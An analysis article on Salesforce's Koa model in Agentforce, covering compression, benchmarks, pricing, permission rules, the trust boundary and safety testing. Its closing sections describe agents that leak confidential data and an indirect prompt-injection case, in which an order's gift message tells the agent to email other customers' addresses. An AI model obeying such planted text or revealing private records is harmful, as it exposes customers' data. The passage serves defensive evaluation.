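Chen and colleagues write that the calibration data was "drawn from the production distribution". Salesforce does not appear to have said whether this includes customer traffic. The data could be real conversations from customers' agents, conversations with Salesforce's own agents, or synthetic text made to resemble either.

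Salesforce said at launch that it used no customer data to train Koa. That could be true even if some customer conversations went through the model during calibration, because calibration happens after training and doesn't teach the model from examples.

The privacy risk would be small in that case, because calibration keeps only a set of scaling factors, and nobody could recover a shopper's address from them. But a regulated customer may need to know about every use of its data, even a harmless one. Salesforce already publishes model cards, which describe how its models work and what they take as input, and it could use one for Koa to disclose whether calibration used customer data.

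### Was it worth it?

Chen and colleagues think the small losses on public tests are worth accepting because the compressed model keeps its performance on CRM work and costs less to run. That is a reasonable priority for Salesforce, whose customers want agents to update orders rather than manage a simulated file system.

The savings from FP8 could be large, though Salesforce hasn't published them. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* gives measurements for a model about a quarter of Koa's size, running on a single Nvidia H200 chip. FP8 raised its output from 1,165 to 2,135 tokens per second with 16 requests at a time, but only from 346 to 387 with one. A busy service like Agentforce would be closer to the 16-request case.

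The case for the trade is weaker on quality because it depends on an improvement in CRM function calling that may not be real. Scores for written replies fell at both of the last two steps, from 0.85 after the public-data stage to 0.82 and then 0.782. The loss of irrelevance detection also matters in CRM work because people often ask an agent for things it can't do.

The comparison with the base model isn't quite fair to Koa either, because Chen and colleagues tested the base at 16-bit precision and the deployed Koa at 8-bit. A company choosing between them would run both in FP8, and Nvidia provides a compressed version of the base. Testing that version the same way would separate the effects of Salesforce's training from those of compression.

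Both public tests measure only tool use. Chen and colleagues said in September that they aimed to preserve "strong general-purpose performance", but they do not appear to have published Koa's results on mathematics, coding, general knowledge or safety. Nvidia reports many such scores for the base model, including 83.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without the same tests for Koa, customers can't tell whether it lost other abilities besides the ability to decline a tool.

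## How is Koa used inside Agentforce, and what limits its actions?

Only Salesforce staff and a few pilot customers appear to be using Koa so far, and none has published measured results. When Koa works on live records, the surrounding software determines which tools and records it can access. This software can block a forbidden action, but it often can't detect when a permitted action is the wrong one.

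### Who can use Koa in December 2026?

Salesforce uses Koa in a Slack agent that helps its employees find information and complete everyday tasks, according to the company's launch release. Salesforce hasn't said how many employees use the agent.

The six pilot customers are 1-800Accountant, Baxter Credit Union, the business-travel company Engine, Formula 1, UChicago Medicine and the accounting-software company Xero. On 15 September, Salesforce said Koa was available "now" to selected pilot customers, and Mint and ITPro both reported that the pilots were under way. Some coverage puts the start in October, but it may have confused Koa with the Nvidia models in Missionforce, a different product that the launch release lists for October.

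Salesforce expects general availability in US regions in "Winter 2026". Winter is only beginning, so Koa could arrive as late as early 2027 and still be on schedule. Salesforce has given no date for other regions, although Formula 1 and Xero are based outside the United States. The company didn't include Koa among the quarter's highlights in its December results.

There doesn't appear to be a public beta of Koa either. A week after the launch, Salesforce's developer guide *Supported Models* listed Nemotron 3 Super as a beta model but did not list Koa. Salesforce recommends turning on beta models only in test systems. A company interested in Koa can therefore test Nemotron 3 Super, Koa's base model, in Agentforce now and repeat the tests once Koa arrives to see what Salesforce's training adds for the company's own agents.

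### What have the pilot customers found?

Four of the six customers are quoted in the launch release, and each quotation mostly describes what the customer hopes Koa will do. John Sahagian of Baxter Credit Union said that Koa "can help" its agents understand members' goals. Andrew Chang, UChicago Medicine's chief marketing officer, said it "can work across those longer, multi-step workflows" and help staff manage complexity. Elia Wallen of Engine wanted a model that reasons precisely rather than one that sounds confident.

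Ryan Teeples of 1-800Accountant came closest to describing how Koa is used now. He said Koa "gives our agents the reasoning" to work through complicated tax and accounting questions, but he didn't say how many questions it had handled or how often it was right. The release includes no quotes from Formula 1 or Xero.

Customers whose pilots were just starting could hardly have had results by launch day, but nearly three months later they could have some. The most useful would be a comparison of Koa with each customer's previous model on the same requests, counting how many requests each model resolved, how many it passed to a person and how many records it changed wrongly. ITPro reported that Rohan Kumar called Koa a "game changer" for Salesforce's own staff, but that description also came without figures.

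### What would it cost?

Salesforce does not appear to have published a price for Koa, so the nearest guide is its general pricing for Agentforce. In May 2025, it introduced Flex Credits at $500 per 100,000 and charged 20 credits, or $0.10, for each agent action (Salesforce, 2025). If every tool call counts as an action, looking up order 1047 and changing its address would cost the shop $0.20.

That price does not depend on which model chose the action, so Salesforce would keep most of any saving from a cheaper model. On CRM-Agent-Bench, the larger Salesforce test from October, Koa's base model cost about 1.5 cents per task at list prices, while GPT-5.5 cost about 17 cents. If Salesforce earned 20 cents from a task with two actions, running GPT-5.5 would use up most of that revenue. A small rented model such as GPT-5.6 Luna would also protect the margin.

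Customers' use of Flex Credits rose by nearly 150% from one quarter to the next, according to MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reports that the more autonomous company agents will spend Flex Credits when they connect through Salesforce's MCP server, which lets outside AI tools use Salesforce's functions. Koa works inside Agentforce, so this charge probably won't affect it.

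### One request, from the model setting to the changed order

Suppose that the online shop could use Koa for its order agent. The request would pass through Agentforce roughly as follows:

1. An administrator selects the model. For the models in Salesforce's guide, she can set a default for all agents or name a different model in Agent Script for one agent or subagent. The shop could use Koa for orders and GPT-5.5 for refunds.
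2. The shopper asks when order 1047 will arrive and whether it can go to her office. Agentforce sends the message to the orders subagent.
3. Agentforce gathers the context. Data 360, Salesforce's data platform, combines records from a company's different systems into a single view of the customer, as Infobae explains.
4. Koa reads the message, the context, the instructions and the list of tools, and writes a call to get_order. The software checks the call, runs it and returns the result.
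5. Koa writes a call to update_shipping_address. The shop's permissions and fixed rules determine whether it can run.
6. If it can, the order system changes the address and Koa tells the shopper. Otherwise, Koa explains the problem or passes the conversation to a person.

Koa's use in Agentforce follows the general pattern that Salesforce set out for Nemotron models in March. Agentforce coordinates the reasoning and actions, and Data 360 provides the context. Infobae reports that Salesforce now calls the software, infrastructure and rules around a model its "Enterprise AI Harness". Agentforce and Data 360 are both part of it.

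Permissions determine which records and fields a user can read or change. An agent working for an employee should have no more access than that employee. A shopper has no Salesforce account, so an agent that serves her needs its own, and the shop has to decide what that account can do. For example, the shop could let the agent change a delivery address but not a price.

Developers can use Agent Script to set fixed rules for the order of the work, including if/then conditions, hand-offs and tool calls, instead of leaving every step to the model, according to The Letter Two's *Salesforce’s Agentforce 360 Aims to Help Companies Escape ‘AI Pilot Purgatory’* (2025). They can also connect these steps to a company's existing automated procedures in Salesforce, according to heise online's *Salesforce Agentforce 360*. For example, a shop that already requires a manager to approve large refunds could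 keep that step.

The shop's earlier specification had an English instruction to change the address only if the order had not shipped. Koa could misread or overlook it. The shop could turn it into a fixed rule with something like this invented fragment:

```
reasoning:
    actions:
        change_address: @actions.update_shipping_address
            available when @variables.verified == True and @variables.shipped == False
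            with order_id = @variables.order_id
            with new_address = ...
        get_person: @utils.escalate
```

The condition shows Koa the address tool only if the shopper has proved who she is and the parcel hasn't shipped. The software fills in the order number from a stored value, so Koa can't change the address on a different order by mistyping a digit. The three dots mean that Koa supplies the new address. The last line lets Koa pass the conversation to a person.

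Rules like these are especially useful with Koa, which is more likely than its base model to call a tool when none fits the request. But someone has to write them, and the stored values they use have to be right. If the software saved the wrong order number earlier in the conversation, the rule would change the wrong order.

### Which of Koa's errors would these checks stop?

The published results give a rough idea. On the 349 or so human-labelled tool calls in the October report, Chen and colleagues measured how often Koa chose the right function, how often the whole call was correct, and how often it chose a function from the allowed set. Together, these rates imply the following counts for the deployed checkpoint:

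| Koa's tool call | Probable count | Would checking the tool list stop it? |
|---|---:|---|
| Right function and arguments | 296 | No need |
| Right function, wrong arguments | 41 | No |
| Wrong function, but an allowed one | 8 | No |
| Function outside the allowed set | 4 | Yes |

Checking that a tool is on the list would therefore stop only about four of the 53 errors. Software can easily make this check, because a function that the agent doesn't have can't run. Most of the errors call the right tool with the wrong details, such as a request to change an address that contains the wrong address.

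Permissions and fixed rules would stop some of the other 49. For instance, if the shop's software supplied the order number, Koa couldn't get that argument wrong. Some of the errors would also be harmless lookups or sensible calls that the labeller didn't choose. Nobody outside Salesforce can tell how many would have damaged a record, because the report doesn't separate calls that read data from calls that change it.

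For the errors that remain, the shop can ask the shopper to confirm the new address before the change, or keep the old one so that an employee can restore it. Confirmation takes an extra message, which would be tiresome for every small update but makes sense for a refund or a parcel. An address that is easy to correct at first becomes expensive to correct once the parcel leaves.

### What does the trust boundary promise?

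Salesforce promises in the launch release that "no customer data crosses the trust boundary during inference". Salesforce doesn't necessarily own the machines inside that boundary. In its guide to supported models, it counts Anthropic's and Amazon's models as inside it, even though they run on Amazon's Bedrock service.

Ten models had this status in September. The beta version of Nemotron 3 Super, which also runs on Bedrock, did not, so a company that wants a Nemotron model inside Salesforce's boundary has a reason to wait for Koa.

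The promise covers the model's processing, not everything the agent does with the result. If the order agent sends the new address to a courier, the address leaves the boundary because the shop asked for it to be sent there. Even if the agent sends it to the wrong courier, Salesforce has kept its promise, because the data never went to an outside model provider.

An agent set to use Koa may still call models that run outside Salesforce's boundary. A custom action can call a language model of its own, for example to summarise a complaint, and Salesforce's guide says that such an action can use any supported model. Partners run many of these models outside the boundary. An administrator who selects Koa for privacy reasons would have to check the agent's actions as well as its main model setting.

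Customers can also use what Salesforce calls data masking to hide personal details before text reaches a model. When masking is on, Salesforce limits every model in its guide to 65,536 tokens at a time, a quarter of the 256K that Chen and colleagues used as Koa's upper limit. If the same limit applies to Koa, customers may have to choose between masking very long case histories and having Koa process them whole.

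Customer conversations could help train the next version of Koa without ever leaving the boundary, so a pilot customer has reason to ask whether Salesforce may use them that way. In the December results, Marc Benioff described "Salesforce Intelligence" as something that "learns from every agent interaction" to improve accuracy. He did not mention Koa, and learning could mean adjusting instructions or searches rather than training a model.

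### Is Koa part of Missionforce?

Some organisations can't send their data to Salesforce's infrastructure. For them, Salesforce plans to offer other Nvidia models through Missionforce, but not Koa.

Missionforce Operations handles procurement, supplier management and logistics. The product was already generally available in US regions when Koa launched, and Salesforce said selected customers would get post-trained Nvidia models for it in October. These models learn from an organisation's operational data and terminology. Agents using them can work inside the customer's environment, even on an isolated network.

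The division makes technical sense. Salesforce can't reach machines on an isolated network, so to run Koa there, the company would have to hand over the model's weights and find another way to deliver updates. An agency that buys military supplies may also have little use for Koa's training in sales and customer support.

Help Net Security reports that Missionforce Foundry, the training platform announced in December, has built-in permissions that control which people and systems can view or act on each piece of information. Users can also trace a piece of data from its source, through the model, to the application that used it. If an agent ordered the wrong part, tracing would help an agency find out why afterward, but it wouldn't prevent the order.

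The only measured result in the Foundry announcement is for finding wildfires in satellite images, a task unrelated to CRM. Salesforce trained Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, an Nvidia model that can process images, to do this. In internal tests, its detection rate rose from 26% to 88.4% with no increase in false alarms. This suggests that adapting a Nemotron model to a narrow task can work very well when the original model is poor at it. Koa had much less to gain because its base model was already good at most of the CRM tasks.

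### What has Salesforce tested about Koa's safety?

The October report covers two safety properties, both concerned with tools. One, which Chen and colleagues call the "non-hallucination rate", is the share of calls in which the model chose a function from the allowed set. It doesn't measure whether Koa invents facts in its replies.

| Model | Human-labelled calls | Synthetic calls |
|---|---:|---:|
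| Koa, deployed checkpoint | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Base | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.4% | 99.5% |

Koa has the highest rate of the tested models on the human-labelled set, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is probably a single call. On the synthetic set, Koa went outside the allowed tools in about 17 of every 1,000 calls, compared with about two for GPT-5.5. Both rates are low, and the software should reject such calls anyway, so the difference matters more for speed and reliability than for safety.

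The other property is whether the model avoids forbidden actions. To complete a task in CRMAgentBench, a model must do this as well as produce the right calls, replies and final data. Koa completed about 84 of the 97 tasks, so it broke no tested prohibition in those. The report does not specify whether Koa did something forbidden in the other 13 or so, or merely failed to finish. The difference would matter a great deal to a shop, because an unfinished request usually leads to a follow-up message, while a forbidden refund loses money.

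CRM-Agent-Bench does score prohibitions separately, so running Koa on it would show whether the model still obeys them as often as its base does.

### Confidential data and hidden instructions

The October report does not test whether Koa keeps information confidential, although Salesforce researchers had found a serious weakness in how language-model agents handle confidentiality more than a year earlier. In May 2025, they published CRMArena-Pro, which tested agents on sales, service and pricing work in simulated companies. The leading agents completed about 58% of the tasks that needed a single exchange, but only about 35% of those in which they had to ask for missing information.

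The agents also showed almost no awareness of confidentiality. When asked for information they should have kept private, they usually tried to provide it. Explicit instructions to protect such information helped, but often made the agents worse at ordinary tasks.

Koa's 87% on CRMAgentBench suggests that agents have since become much better at completing tasks, although the two tests have different tasks. But this doesn't necessarily make them better at protecting confidential information, because a more capable agent is also better at finding information it shouldn't reveal.

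Koa's training could even have made this worse, because its main scoring rule rewards answers backed by a tool call. If the shopper asks where her neighbour's parcel is going, looking up the neighbour's order and reading out the address would count as a well-supported answer, while refusing would leave the question unresolved. Chen and colleagues mention that the judge in some environments also had rules about scope, which may have covered cases like this. It isn't clear whether Koa was ever trained on such cases.

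The shop can verify the shopper and let the lookup tool return only her own orders, so the neighbour's address never reaches the model and the shop doesn't have to rely on Koa to withhold it. That works well for records that belong to one person. It is harder to protect information that the agent needs for its job but shouldn't repeat, such as the largest discount a salesperson may offer.

Malicious instructions in data are a related problem, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. An attacker might place an order and use the gift message to tell the assistant to email her the addresses from the last 50 orders. When an agent later looks up that order, the model receives the message in the same stream of text as the shop's real instructions. The model should treat the message as data, but the way language models read text doesn't guarantee that it will.

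The damage would depend mostly on the agent's tools. An agent with access only to that one order could do little, but one with tools to search all orders and send email could leak the addresses, even though Koa ran entirely inside the trust boundary. Each call would use an allowed tool and might pass every permission check, so the non-hallucination rate would not reveal the problem.

Salesforce has a separate small model that scans messages for attacks, so some planted instructions should never reach Koa. The company does not appear to have published how many get through, or how often Koa obeys those that do. It could measure both by planting instructions in the records of CRMAgentBench's simulated companies and rerunning the same 97 tasks. The existing checks on forbidden actions and final data would catch many successful attacks, but Salesforce would need to add a check for private information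 in Koa's replies.
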